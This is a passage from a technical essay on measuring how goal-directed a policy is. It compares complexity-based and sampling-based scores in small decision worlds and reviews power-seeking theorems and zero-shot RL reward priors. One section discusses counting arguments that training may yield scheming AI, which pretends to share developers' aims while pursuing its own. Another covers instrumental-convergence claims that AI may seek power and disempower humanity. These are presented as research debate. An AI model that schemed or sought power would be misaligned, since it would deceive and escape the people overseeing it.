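Vanessa Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, takes the best goal instead of a sum. Her measure uses Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that produces something. In the form that Xu and Rivera give, it is

g(π) = sup over u and M of [min K(π′) − K(u, M)]

Here u is a utility function and M is an idealised computer whose programs define the agent's prior beliefs about its environment. The minimum is over every policy π′ that achieves at least as much expected utility as π, given those beliefs. "Sup", short for supremum, means the largest value that choices of u and M can reach or approach.

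A policy therefore gets a high value if some simple goal and simple beliefs exist for which every equally successful policy is complicated. Needless complexity doesn't raise the value. If a policy adds pointless movements to an easy task, a simpler policy does the task just as well, and the minimum over equally successful policies is based on the simpler one. A goal that consists of following π exactly doesn't raise the value either, because it is about as complicated as π, so subtracting the goal's complexity cancels the gain.

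The value for a policy π can't exceed its complexity K(π), since π is itself one of the policies π′. Kosoy interprets the measure as roughly the number of bits in a policy's description that contribute to its agency. AIXI, an ideal agent that plans perfectly under a prior over all computable environments, has an infinite value because no program can implement it, so no policy with a finite description performs as well.

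The measure behaves very differently from G if we apply the same formula to a small, fixed, fully known environment. For any goal u, a short program can find an optimal policy by trying every policy, so that policy's complexity is at most K(u) plus the length of the program. The difference K(π′) − K(u) then has a fixed upper limit, and the garden policy gets no credit for its 12 bits. It gets credit under G because UPS describes a policy only by its full table. Kosoy expects to replace Kolmogorov complexity with a measure suited to agents with limited computing power, under which a policy that is easy to specify but hard to compute could count as complex.

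### The best goal, with no penalty

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, also look for the single best goal, but their main measure doesn't subtract the cost of naming it. They call it maximum entropy goal-directedness, or MEG. For a given utility function, they consider the policies that reach each possible level of expected utility while being as random as possible in other respects. They then find the one that best predicts the system's actions and compare it with uniform guessing:

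MEG(π) = max over π′ of the average, under π, of Σ [log π′(action) − log 1/|A|]

The sum covers every decision in a run. If the utility function is unknown, the measure also takes the maximum over a permitted set of utility functions.

Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it always goes to the cheese, a model of a cheese-seeking mouse predicts its choice perfectly and saves the full 1 bit. If it goes to the cheese 80% of the time, the best model predicts the cheese with probability 0.8 and saves 0.28 bits on average. If it chooses at random, the best model saves nothing.

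MEG and G give quite different results in the five-room building. The agent makes one choice in each room, and MEG may use any utility function over the eight outcomes. In the last row of the table, the set-up changes so that every door has its own reward.

| Policy | log₂ G | MEG, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| always the garden | 12 | 15 |
| a different outcome from each room | minus infinity | 3.4 |
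| any policy, if each door has its own reward | 0 | 15 |

For the garden policy, the difference is the 3 bits needed to name the garden. MEG gives the scattered policy a positive score because it can use a utility function that ranks the five outcomes the policy reaches equally and the other three lower. This gives each choice a probability of 1/5 instead of 1/8, which saves log₂ (8/5) = 0.68 bits per room. But specifying which five of the eight outcomes are good takes log₂ 56 = 5.8 bits, so a complete description of this kind would be 2.4 bits longer than the table.

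When each door has its own reward, MEG is maximal for every policy, because some utility function rewards exactly the doors that policy takes. Specifying that utility function takes as many bits as the table, and G is 1 for all policies. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that with a rich enough set of utility functions, every deterministic policy is maximally goal-directed towards its own actions. They avoid this by measuring goals over other variables, such as states, and mention a penalty for complex utility functions as an alternative.

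They also tested how MEG changes as a goal becomes easier to satisfy. In a small grid world with a cliff, they widened the rewarded region in stages from one square to four and measured policies that were optimal for each version. MEG with respect to the actual reward fell as the region grew, because a wider region leaves more good policies and so predicts less about which one the agent follows. In coding terms, describing the agent's policy once the goal is known takes more bits when the region is wider. MEG stayed high when a neural network searched for the utility function, because the agents went to the nearest rewarded squares, and a utility function that rewarded only those squares predicted this better than the true one.

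### The price of a sparse reward function

Uniform sparsity sampling (USS) should favour goals with short descriptions. With 40 transitions, USS first draws the number of rewarded transitions, k. All 40 values are equally likely, so stating k takes log₂ 40, or about 5.3 bits. Stating which transitions have rewards takes another log₂ C(40, k) bits, where C(40, k) is the number of ways to choose k transitions from 40.

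| Rewarded transitions | How many (bits) | Which ones (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 10.6 |
| 2 | 5.3 | 9.6 | 14.9 |
| 3 | 5.3 | 13.3 | 18.6 |
| 20 | 5.3 | 37.0 | 42.3 |
| 40 | 5.3 | 0 | 5.3 |

These totals don't include the rewards' values. Specifying the locations takes the most bits when half of the transitions have rewards, and none when all of them do. Dense reward functions take many bits to describe because of their values. Even one bit per reward, for its sign, adds 40 bits to the last row.

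A policy in the corresponding ten-state world takes 20 bits to write as a table. Under USS with k drawn evenly and one bit for each sign, a reward function takes at least 11.6 bits if it has one reward, 16.9 if it has two, and 21.6 if it has three. Describing the policy by a single goal can therefore take fewer bits than the table only if the goal has one or two rewards. Ties between optimal policies would add bits to the goal-based description.

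USS can still assign short codes to policies that need more rewards, because it sums over reward functions. There are about 138 billion ways to place 20 rewards but only about a million policies, so many placements lead to the same policy, and the code doesn't have to specify which one occurred. A high USS score therefore doesn't show that any sparse goal explains the policy, because the policy's probability may come mostly from many dense goals.

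If the probability of each k is proportional to 1/k, describing the location of a single reward takes 7.4 bits instead of 10.6, while describing the locations of 20 rewards takes slightly more than before, 43.4 bits. This widens the gap between the two, but in such a small world it is still hard to find a description shorter than the table.

Sparse goals have a greater advantage in larger worlds. With 2,500 states and four actions, the table takes 5,000 bits. There are 10,000 transitions, and under Xu and Rivera's rule for larger systems, 1% of them have rewards. Specifying which 100 transitions have rewards takes about 803 bits. At a generous ten bits per value, the whole reward function takes about 1,800 bits. A reward function with a value for every transition would need 10,000 bits for the signs alone.

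### Probability and Kolmogorov complexity

These code lengths depend on the chosen distribution. They can be far from the length of the shortest possible description, because USS doesn't give a shorter code to a regular pattern, such as a reward on every white square of a chessboard. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, which accounts for all such patterns, −log₂ P(π | URS) measures a policy only against a distribution of independent, uniform rewards.

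A famous result called the coding theorem does connect probability with Kolmogorov complexity. Imagine giving random bits as a program to a universal computer, which can run any program. If P(x) is the probability that it outputs x, then

2^(−K(x)) ≤ P(x) ≤ 2^(−K(x) + c)

where the constant c doesn't depend on x. The left-hand inequality is easy to see, since the shortest program for x is K(x) bits long and already has probability 2^(−K(x)). The right-hand one is much less obvious. It implies that all the other programs for x together can raise its probability by no more than a constant factor. For a universal computer, then, the sum and the best single description always agree to within a constant. A gap like the six bits in the garden example can't grow without limit.

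URS doesn't meet the theorem's conditions. Its random inputs are rewards, and a fixed procedure for solving the MDP turns them into policies. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, study what remains of the theorem for computable procedures of this kind. Given the procedure, a short program can list every output with its probability and build an efficient code from the list. An output with high probability therefore has a short description. For policies this means

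K(π | world) ≤ |S| log₂ |A| − log₂ G(π) + c

where K(π | world) is the length of the shortest program for π when the world, the reward distribution and the solving procedure are already available.

The inequality implies that a policy with a large saving has a short description given the world, but the converse can fail. Suppose a building has its doors in the same order in every room. A policy that takes door 1 in room 1, door 2 in room 2 and so on follows a very short rule, yet URS never produces it. The inequality's constant is also a problem in small worlds, where a policy has only 20 bits and the program that builds the code could easily be longer.

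Dingle and colleagues found a closer relationship in several natural and artificial systems, including models of RNA folding and financial trading. Simple outputs tended to be much more probable than complex ones, which they call simplicity bias. They expect it when the procedure is simple and nonlinear, has many possible outputs and far more inputs than outputs, and doesn't generate many patterns that merely look random.

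Turning rewards into policies meets most of these conditions, but it can easily fail the first, that the procedure be simple, because the procedure includes the world. In a world with ten states and four actions, a random table of where each action leads takes 40 × log₂ 10 ≈ 133 bits, more than six times as many as a policy. The world then largely determines which policies are probable. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* requires a simple procedure for this reason, and notes that researchers still don't know exactly which systems show simplicity bias.

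Dingle and colleagues showed the problem using procedures based on a 32 × 32 matrix. With a random matrix, more than half of the inputs led to fewer than 0.1% of the outputs, but those outputs weren't especially simple. A matrix with a simple structure favoured a similarly small share of outputs, and those were simple. In the building, if the doors are in the same order in every room, the eight policies that URS produces have the form "always take door n". If the order is random in each room, the eight favoured policies look like random lists of doors to anyone without a plan of the building.

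So −log₂ P(π | URS) is more likely to follow Kolmogorov complexity in a large world with short rules, such as a regular grid, than in a randomly wired one. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) argues that neural networks meet the conditions. A network's many real-valued parameters determine one discrete result, a yes-or-no function, as real-valued rewards determine a policy. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* lists neural networks, protein structures and differential equations among the systems where researchers have observed the bias.

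Even where the bias exists, it is a better guide to typical draws than to arbitrary policies. Dingle and colleagues expect most random inputs to produce outputs close to the upper limit on probability, although many individual outputs fall far below it. According to *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, the further an output falls below the limit, the simpler the inputs that produce it. "Stay, stay" looks like such an output. Its rule is very short, but its draw probability is only 2.9% at γ = 0.9, because the rewards for staying in A and staying in B must be nearly equal. Once we know one reward, we need fewer digits to describe the other.

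Replacing URS and UPS with universal priors, which weight everything by the length of its shortest program, would make the coding theorem apply again but remove most of what the comparison measures. In a known finite world, a fixed program turns any reward function into an optimal policy, and another short program turns any policy into a reward function that penalises every action the policy doesn't take. A policy's shortest description through a goal and its shortest direct description therefore differ by at most a constant, whether the policy is purposeful or aimless. Orseau and colleagues note half of this result. A universal prior over devices includes a device that works out what an agent would do, so describing an agent as a device never takes a much longer program than describing it as an agent.

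As a remedy, Orseau and colleagues suggest counting computing time against a device, which penalizes devices that imitate an agent's planning. But their agents' own planning isn't penalized, so if any device can also be written as an agent, everything may now look like an agent. To compensate, they suggest doubling the description length of a goal. In the building, the goal of going to the garden would then take 6 bits instead of 3, still 9 fewer than a 15-bit table. A reward function that spelled out a scattered policy door by door would take 30 bits, twice as many as the table.

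## How the choice of sampling distribution changes the score

The score G depends on the distribution from which rewards are sampled, just as a code designed for one distribution of rewards can be a poor code for another. The table shows how large this effect can be for the policy "switch, switch", which alternates between A and B forever. It compares this policy with "stay, switch", which settles in A, under seven ways of sampling independent rewards. The comparison assumes that γ is close to 1, so the optimal policy is the one that reaches the loop with the highest average reward.

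| Rewards | Draw probability of "switch, switch" | Its score G | Draw probability of "stay, switch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| on states, any continuous distribution | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| on transitions, uniform from −1 to 1 | 0.292 | 1.17 | 0.354 |
| on transitions, Gaussian | 0.304 | 1.22 | 0.348 |
| on transitions, Cauchy | 0.333 | 1.33 | 0.333 |
| on transitions, uniform and then raised to the ninth power | 0.356 | 1.43 | 0.322 |
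| on one transition, positive or negative | 0.375 | 1.50 | 0.250 |
| on one transition, always positive | 0.500 | 2.00 | 0.250 |

The score for "switch, switch" ranges from 0 to 2, although the policy and the world stay the same. "Stay, switch" scores higher in the first three rows, the two policies tie under Cauchy rewards, and "switch, switch" scores higher in the last three rows. So how we sample rewards affects whether a guard who walks between two posts counts as more goal-directed than one who stands at a single post.

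### Why heavy tails and sparse rewards favour longer loops

As before, *a* and *b* are the rewards for staying in A and in B, and *m* is the average of the two rewards for moving between them. "Switch, switch" is optimal when *m* is greater than both *a* and *b*.

With Gaussian rewards, which follow a bell curve, let each reward have mean 0 and variance 1. Averaging two of them halves the variance, so *m* has variance 1/2. The differences m − a and m − b each have variance 1/2 + 1 = 3/2. Both contain *m*, so they have a covariance of 1/2 and a correlation of (1/2)/(3/2) = 1/3. For two Gaussian variables with mean zero and correlation ρ, the chance that both are positive is

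1/4 + arcsin(ρ)/(2π)

which comes to 0.304 when ρ is 1/3.

The Cauchy distribution is also bell-shaped, but extreme values are so common that it has no mean. Unusually, the average of two independent Cauchy rewards has the same distribution as one of them. So *a*, *b* and *m* are three independent draws from one distribution, and each is the largest a third of the time.

A longer loop contains more rewards, so it is more likely to include a very large one, but it also averages that reward over more steps. Under uniform or Gaussian rewards, the largest reward is usually not much larger than the next largest, so half of it is less than the next largest. If one reward is a thousand times larger than the rest, half of it is still larger than any other.

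Raising uniform rewards to increasingly high odd powers makes the reward with the largest magnitude dominate. A quarter of the time, the dominant reward is positive and lies on one of the two moves between A and B, so alternating is optimal. Another quarter of the time, it is a penalty for staying in one of the states. This rules out staying there, and alternating beats staying in the other state half the time. The total approaches 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, the same as when only one transition has a reward. With the ninth power, it is already 0.356.

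When only one transition has a positive reward, dividing a loop's reward by its length puts long loops at almost no disadvantage, because every loop that misses the reward earns nothing. In a larger world, the best loop is then the shortest one that includes the rewarded transition. A loop of six transitions can be the best for six different single rewards, if no shorter loop includes any of them, while a loop that stays in one place can be the best for only one. This effect depends on the world having distinct loops of this kind. Xu, Ngo and Soto saw little sign of it in randomly wired worlds, where optimal policies seemed to be spread almost evenly however sparse the rewards were.

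### Rewards on states, on transitions, or in between

State rewards are a special case of transition rewards, in which staying in A has the same reward as moving to A, and likewise for B. Alternating between A and B is then optimal only when it ties with another policy, so its score is 0.

For intermediate cases, suppose the rewards are Gaussian and the rewards for the two ways of arriving in the same state have correlation r. The correlation between m − a and m − b is then (1/2 − r)/(3/2 − r). As r rises from 0 to 1, the draw probability of "switch, switch" falls from 0.304 to 0, and it is exactly 1/4 when r is 1/2. A policy that alternates is therefore more likely than chance to be optimal if the agent's goals depend mostly on how it arrives, and less likely if they depend mostly on where it arrives. Sampling every transition reward independently assumes that the destination has no influence,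 which is odd for most things people call goals.

### The discount factor

At γ = 0, any continuous distribution with independent, identically distributed transition rewards gives each of the four policies a probability of 1/4. The shape of the distribution starts to matter only when the agent looks further ahead. For Gaussian rewards, the probability of "switch, switch" at any discount factor is

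1/4 + arcsin(γ/(1 + γ + γ²))/(2π)

by the same argument as before.

Alternating ranks first for γ below 0.5 with uniform rewards and for γ below 0.618 with Gaussian rewards. At γ = 0.55, the most goal-directed policy therefore differs between the two distributions, even though both are dense and symmetric and neither has heavy tails. At γ = 0.618 with Gaussian rewards, three policies each have a probability of 0.30 and "stay, stay" has 0.10. With state rewards, or with a reward on one transition, the draw probabilities do not depend on γ when 0 < γ < 1.

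### Gains and losses

Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policies are optimal in a world that never ends, so drawing rewards from 0 to 1 gives the same scores as drawing them from −1 to 1. In the two-state world, the scores depend on whether the extreme rewards are gains or losses.

An exponential distribution makes most rewards small and a few large. If the rewards are gains, "switch, switch" has a draw probability of 0.361 (13/36), compared with 0.319 for "stay, switch". Reversing the sign of every reward makes the extremes losses, and the probabilities become 0.25 for "switch, switch" and 0.375 for "stay, switch". A loop of two transitions has twice as many chances of including a large loss as a loop of one, and a large loss is enough to rule the loop out even when halved.

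When only one transition has a nonzero reward, "switch, switch" scores 2 if that reward is always positive. If it is always negative, every policy scores 1.

### Breaking ties

We calculate the draw probability as if we chose at random among tied policies, but software often doesn't choose this way. Suppose a program breaks every tie by taking the first action in its list, and a single transition has a reward of random sign. The positive rewards cause no ties, but each of the four possible negative rewards leaves two optimal policies.

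| Policy | Score with random choice | "Stay" listed first | "Switch" listed first |
|---|---|---|---|
| stay, stay | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| stay, switch | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| switch, stay | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| switch, switch | 1.5 | 1 | 2 |

If "stay" is listed first, all four policies score 1, and the measure can't distinguish any policy from random behaviour. If "switch" is listed first, the scores are the same as for a reward that is always positive. List order has nothing to do with goals, so a study that uses sparse rewards should report how it broke ties. Giving the other transitions tiny random rewards would avoid the problem but would technically make the rewards dense.

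### How finely to divide outcomes

Suppose an agent must choose between two doors. One leads to the street, and the other leads to a hall, from which the agent can go to the kitchen or the garden. The rewards for the street, the kitchen and the garden are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, and the delay in the hall is too short to matter. Each destination is the best with probability 1/3, so going to the hall is optimal with probability 2/3.

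A policy must also specify what to do in the hall, even if it never goes there. The two policies that choose the hall each have a draw probability of 1/3 and a score of 1.33. The two that choose the street each have a draw probability of 1/6 and a score of 0.67.

Now suppose we treat the kitchen and the garden as a single state, "home". The agent then has two outcomes to choose from, each door is optimal with probability 1/2, and both policies score 1. If we instead keep the kitchen and the garden separate and divide the street into ten stretches that the agent can choose between, the hall is optimal with probability 2/12. In general, a door that leads to n of N outcomes is optimal with probability n/N. We can therefore raise or lower this probability almost as much as we like by describing one part of the world in more detail.

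A finer description has this effect only if the agent can choose between the new outcomes. If a coin flip decided between the kitchen and the garden, the value of the hall would be the average of their rewards. With rewards drawn from a symmetric distribution, that average would exceed the street's reward exactly half the time.

The hall's higher score isn't necessarily a mistake, since an agent in the hall can satisfy more preferences than one in the street. But that is informative only if the outcomes we distinguish are ones an agent might plausibly value differently, and we can't determine which ones those are from the mathematics of MDPs.

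### Comparisons that hold for most permutations

*Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* acknowledges that what optimal policies tend to do seems to depend on one's prior beliefs about rewards. The paper avoids choosing a single prior by looking for comparisons that hold across rearrangements of every prior. The orbit of a distribution over state rewards, or of a single reward function, is the set of all versions that reassign its rewards among the states. One action tends to be optimal over another if, for every starting distribution, at least as many versions in the orbit favour the first action as favour the second.

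For example, suppose the rewards are 5 for the street, 2 for the kitchen and 0 for the garden, which makes the street optimal. There are six ways to assign these rewards to the three outcomes. The street gets the 5 in two of them and an outcome beyond the hall gets it in the other four, so two thirds of the permutations favour the hall. A reward function that values only the street has three versions in its orbit, and two of them favour the hall.

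The general proof works by swapping rewards between states. If we swap the rewards of the street and the kitchen, any reward function that made the street strictly best now makes the hall strictly best. The swap never turns two different reward functions into the same one, so each reward function that favours the street has a separate counterpart that favours the hall. The same argument applies in larger worlds whenever the futures available after one action include a copy of those available after another, provided that certain conditions stop the agent from reaching the same states by a third route.

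If rewards are independent and identically distributed across states, permuting them among the states leaves the distribution unchanged, so its orbit has only one member. The hall is then at least as likely to be optimal as the street, whether each reward is drawn from a uniform, Gaussian, Cauchy or any other distribution. Other results show that agents that maximise average reward tend to end up in larger sets of possible loops. In Pac-Man, dying leads to one unchanging "game over" screen, while surviving leaves many other places to settle, so under most permutations of any reward function, the agent does better by staying alive.

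These results concern how often an action is optimal, and an action that leaves more options open isn't always optimal more often. In one of the paper's examples, one action keeps three destinations within reach and another keeps only two of them. With uniform rewards, the first action gives the agent more power, measured by the average reward it could obtain (3/4 compared with 2/3). Yet the first action is optimal only a third of the time, because it is a longer route to the two destinations that both actions can reach.

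Permuting the rewards can't show whether "switch, switch" or "stay, switch" scores higher in general. We can apply the same test to the four transition rewards, with γ close to 1. If the rewards are 4, 3, 1 and 0, alternating has the highest average in 4 of the 24 arrangements and staying in A has it in 10. If they are 1, 0, 0 and 0, alternating has the highest average in 2 of the 4 arrangements and staying in A has it in 1. The two sets of rewards favour different policies, so neither policy scores higher under every distribution. This is the same reversal as in the first table.

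The method also doesn't give a policy a number, because it guarantees only that at least half of the permutations agree with a comparison, while G requires the exact share of reward functions for which the policy is optimal. Later work narrows this gap slightly. Turner (2022) reports in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that the proportion of settings that lead to power-seeking grows with the amount of power at stake, and that the tendency extends to many decision procedures that aren't optimal.

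Permutations also don't solve the problem of how to divide outcomes, because they treat every state as one unit. If the map divides the street into ten stretches, the futures available in the street contain a copy of those beyond the hall, and the theorem favours the street instead.

Counting permutations also gives each one equal weight. The paper says in a footnote that people may be more likely to specify some versions than others, and adds in its discussion that designers usually try to choose a good reward function. In practice, they often reward recognisable features, such as eating a dot in Pac-Man. Reassigning the rewards at random among all the possible screens would hardly ever produce another reward function based on a recognisable feature. A claim about most permutations can therefore be very different from a claim about most reward functions that someone would use.

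### Whether counting goals has any authority

Giving equal weight to every permutation, or to every reward between −1 and 1, applies the principle of indifference, which is that we should treat possibilities as equally likely if we have no reason to favour any of them. Its use for goals has been controversial in debates about AI risk, where it appears in counting arguments. *Counting arguments in AI safety* (2026) describes their general form: there are many more Xs than Ys in the space we draw from, so we should expect an X unless we have a strong reason to expect a Y.

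One such argument concerns scheming, in which an AI system pretends to share its developers' aims while planning to pursue its own. Joe Carlsmith, who wrote a long report on the subject, argued that a system with almost any long-term goal could do well in training by scheming, whereas a system that isn't scheming needs fairly specific goals. In this sense there are more possible schemers than non-schemers, so other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

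Belrose and Pope (2024) reply with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion, in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. Their example is a neural network trained on 992 four-digit addition problems. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers to each, so nearly all the functions that fit the 992 examples give wrong answers to the rest. Counting functions would lead us to expect the network to memorise its examples and fail on new problems, but networks trained this way do learn to add. Belrose and Pope conclude that training is nothing like a uniform draw from the functions that fit the data.

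They blame the principle of indifference, which gives different answers depending on how we divide the possibilities. If we divide them into "it happens" and "it doesn't", every event has a probability of one half. One paradox they cite involves a factory that makes cubes with sides of up to one metre. If every side length is equally likely, half the cubes have sides shorter than half a metre. If every volume is equally likely, only an eighth do. Drawing rewards uniformly differs in the same way from drawing their ninth roots uniformly, and the difference changed which policy ranked higher in the first table.

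In the discussion below the essay, one commenter replied that counting and simplicity amount to the same thing. If goals are specified by strings of bits, a simple goal leaves many bits free, so many strings correspond to it. On this view, counting arguments correctly predict that networks will generalise, because simple functions correspond to more settings of a network's parameters. Another reply was that counting always requires a measure, and that most goals conflict with human values under every reasonable measure. A critic of these replies objected that once possibilities have unequal weights, counting them adds nothing to the argument. If a biased coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 flips, almost every possible guess about its bias is wrong, but we can still be confident that the bias is close to 0.6.

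Both sides of this exchange agree that the number of possible goals doesn't support a conclusion until the goals are weighted. They disagree about whether the right weights are known well enough to make a prediction. The critics have the stronger case that uniform weights don't describe training, since the addition example shows how badly predictions based on them can fail. But that example doesn't show that training favours harmless goals, because a system could generalise well on its task and still have an unwanted goal.

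The score G applies indifference twice, once to actions (UPS) and once to rewards (URS). If both gave the same distribution over policies, every policy would score 1, so any other score depends on the two distributions being different. Belrose and Pope discuss a proposal by the philosopher Michael Huemer to apply indifference only to whichever variable explains the other. In a planning program that receives a reward function and computes a policy, the rewards explain the actions. Belrose and Pope doubt that this is true of a trained network. They think it learns a collection of habits, and that people attribute goals to it afterwards.

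How much the choice of sampling distribution matters depends on how the score is used. If G is treated only as a difference between code lengths, it requires no claim about where goals come from, because anyone can design a code for any distribution. Using G as evidence that a policy came from pursuing a goal requires a sampling distribution that resembles the goals such a system might have. Uniform rewards are convenient, but nobody has shown that they resemble those goals.

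### Gallow's randomly drawn desires

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that goals are random and asks what follows. His target is instrumental convergence, the claim that very different goals give an agent reason to pursue the same means, such as survival and resources. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires assign a number to every way the world could be.

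He first proves that for any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour the first and infinitely many favour the second. Counting desires therefore can't show which act is more likely, so he puts a probability distribution over them. He assumes that the numbers desires assign to possible worlds are independent across worlds and have the same mean, and that each number is as likely to be a given amount above the mean as below it. Under these assumptions, for any two acts, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one.

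With more than two options, biases appear, including one towards acts that leave less to chance, which Gallow derives for normally distributed (Gaussian) desires. Suppose two acts have certain outcomes and a coin flip decides which of two other outcomes a third act leads to. The value of the third act is an average of two independent numbers, so the calculation is the same as for "switch, switch", and the act is best with probability 0.304 instead of 1/3. In the same comparison, the bias disappears with Cauchy desires and reverses with uniform desires raised to the ninth power, so that Sia is more likely to prefer the gamble than either certain outcome.

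Gallow also finds biases towards preserving one's own desires and towards acts that allow more choices later, but not towards survival, resources or technology in general. He concludes that these biases at best weakly support the claim that catastrophe is the default outcome of creating a superintelligence. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, similarly concludes that no leading defence of instrumental convergence establishes a version strong enough to support the argument that AI systems will seek power and disempower humanity.

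An obvious objection to Gallow's set-up is that nobody's desires are independent across possible worlds. Someone who values a world highly will usually value one that differs from it by a single grain of sand almost as highly. In a discussion of a draft of the paper, Gallow agreed that his probability distribution was the part to object to, and asked objectors which one he should use instead. The question is fair, because rejecting the uniform distribution doesn't identify a replacement, and anyone who says that some behaviour serves "most goals" has to specify a distribution or restrict the claim to permutations.

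### Reward priors in zero-shot reinforcement learning

Researchers in zero-shot reinforcement learning must also choose a distribution over reward functions. They train an agent in a world without rewards, then give it a reward function and expect it to act well immediately. Its average performance depends on which reward functions it will receive, which nobody knows during training. *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly* (Ollivier, 2025) derives ways to train such agents for several reward priors that assume as little as possible.

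His simplest dense prior, white noise, gives every state an independent Gaussian reward. A smoother version makes rewards similar in states that tend to follow one another, which addresses the objection about independence. His simplest sparse prior rewards a single target state. A family of priors between white noise and the single-target prior resembles USS. It picks a number k, then picks k states and gives them random rewards. With k = 1 and a positive reward, it is the single-target prior. As k grows, it approaches white noise if the rewards are Gaussian and scaled down to match.

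These priors depend on how often each state appears in the training data. The single-target prior picks states in proportion to their frequency. Suppose the street accounts for half the data and the kitchen and garden for a quarter each. Going to the hall is then optimal with probability 1/2. Dividing the kitchen and garden more finely doesn't change this, because their parts still account for half the data. This removes the effect of dividing outcomes, but the result now depends on how the data was collected.

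White noise doesn't have this advantage. The variance of a state's reward is one divided by the state's frequency, so rarer states have more variable rewards. The hall is then optimal with probability 0.696, slightly more than the 2/3 we get with equal variances. This probability rises towards 1 as we divide the kitchen and garden further.

The prior also changes what a trained agent does. An agent that could store an optimal policy for every reward function would behave the same way under any prior. Real agents can keep only a short summary of each reward function, and the prior determines what is worth keeping. Ollivier analyses the extreme case, where the agent keeps only one number and can move directly to any state. Under any dense Gaussian prior, the best such agent compares the rewards of just two states and goes to the better one. A smoother prior only moves the two states further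 apart, because neighbouring states have similar rewards and comparing them would reveal little.

Under the single-target prior, the best summary identifies the target, so it only needs to assign each state a different number, and the agent can go to any of them. If there are a hundred equally common states, an agent that considers only two of them would find the target 2% of the time. Ollivier sees the narrow behaviour as a sign that Gaussian priors don't match the tasks people care about. He recommends mixing dense and sparse priors, but says it is unclear how much this would help.

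Mixing is equally easy for G, since the draw probability under a mixture is the weighted average of the separate probabilities. If we combine uniform transition rewards with a single reward of random sign, again with γ close to 1, "stay, switch" scores higher than "switch, switch" when less than a third of the draws are single-reward, and lower when more than a third are. Mixing does limit the effect of choosing a bad prior, because with equal weights, no policy's code is more than one bit longer than it would be under whichever of the two priors gives it the shorter code.

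## Experiments in small environments, a taxi game and language models

In 2024, Xu and co-authors tested the score on thousands of small random worlds, a taxi game and a language model. In the small worlds, a program could find an exactly optimal policy for every reward function it sampled. In the taxi game, they instead trained an agent on each reward function. They used no reward functions with the language model.

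### Ten thousand random worlds

Xu and Rivera generated 10,000 worlds, each with ten states and four actions per state. Actions were deterministic, and every state had a self-loop, an action that leads back to the same state. The discount factor was 0.9. In half of the worlds they drew rewards by USS and computed an optimal policy, and in the other half they picked a policy at random. Classifiers then had to distinguish the optimal policies from the random ones without seeing the rewards. The results were similar when they used URS instead of USS.

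The experiments used two types of classifier, logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of its inputs into a probability, and a small neural network with three layers, 64 units wide. Some classifiers received the whole policy and the world's transitions, and others received summaries. The summaries covered the distance to a loop, the loop's length, the states where the policy stays put, and its "out-arrows", which are the total of the number of states within one step of each state it visits.

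Self-loops were the most useful input, followed by out-arrows and then by the distance to a loop. Combining inputs raised accuracy by only about one to four percentage points, and the neural network did no better than logistic regression. Policies with many out-arrows were more likely to come from sampled rewards, while those with many self-loops were more likely to be random.

The number of self-loops in a policy is a strong clue to whether it is random or optimal. Suppose exactly one action in each state stays put, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A random policy then stays put in 2.5 of the ten states on average, and in two or more of them 76% of the time. An optimal policy under URS with γ close to 1 goes to the single best loop from every state, so it stays put in at most one state, which is also why "stay, stay" scored low. A rule that calls a policy random if it has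 two or more self-loops, and optimal otherwise, would be right 88% of the time. At γ = 0.9 the rule would do somewhat worse, because an optimal agent sometimes stays in a nearby loop rather than travelling to the best one.

Xu and Rivera conclude that their metric is connected to power-seeking, since Turner's group had found that optimal policies tend to keep options open. The evidence for this is weak. The out-arrow count is a total over every state the policy visits, so a policy that stays in its starting state gets at most four, while one that passes through five states can get 20. The count therefore depends largely on how far a policy travels, which also explains why it adds little information beyond the count of self-loops. And because the labels recorded only whether a policy was optimal for sampled rewards, the experiment shows that optimal policies move around more than random ones,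 but it can't show that policies that move around have goals.

The full list of actions and transitions contains everything needed to calculate the score, but logistic regression can't make good use of it. Whether action 3 in state 5 is a self-loop depends on the policy and the world together, and the weighted sum in logistic regression can't combine the two. Xu and Rivera suggest a graph neural network, which passes information along the connections between states, and used one for the taxi game.

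The distance to a loop has a different weakness. A commenter on Xu, Ngo and Soto's post pointed out that an agent whose default action does nothing enters a loop at once. The commenter had used another measure, based on the eigenvalues of the table of moves that a policy produces, which describe how quickly the system settles down. The measure adds up the absolute values of their real parts, and a lower total means a more coherent policy. In the two-state world, the total is 1 for each policy that settles in one state and 2 for both "stay, stay" and "switch, switch", so the measure agrees with Wentworth's test there, though the commenter had not tried it much.

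### Where the classifiers found nothing

The same classifiers could not distinguish USS policies from URS policies. Xu, Ngo and Soto were only partly surprised, because the two methods had given nearly equal results in these worlds. They thought a more extreme contrast might be needed to produce a visible effect, such as zero rewards on 39 of the 40 transitions instead of about half.

They were a little surprised that classifiers could distinguish each method's policies from random ones but could not tell the two methods' policies apart. This is expected if the two methods produce nearly the same policies, because the ratio of USS to URS is then close to 1 for every policy, and even a perfect classifier would return a probability close to one half. So the failure shows that, in worlds of this size, this version of USS hardly changes which policies result, not that sparsity is impossible to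 measure.

Xu and Rivera found that making the rewards sparser didn't change the spread in the worlds with random transition probabilities, where the most common optimal policy came up only one to three times in 10,000 draws. Worlds with deterministic outcomes but random connections gave a similar, slightly weaker result.

Such low counts could occur even if URS strongly favoured some policies. If URS drew evenly from just 75,000 of the million or so policies, each of these would score 14, and there would still be about a 40% chance that none came up more than three times. A perfect classifier could then separate URS from UPS with 96% accuracy, because only one random policy in 14 would be among those 75,000.

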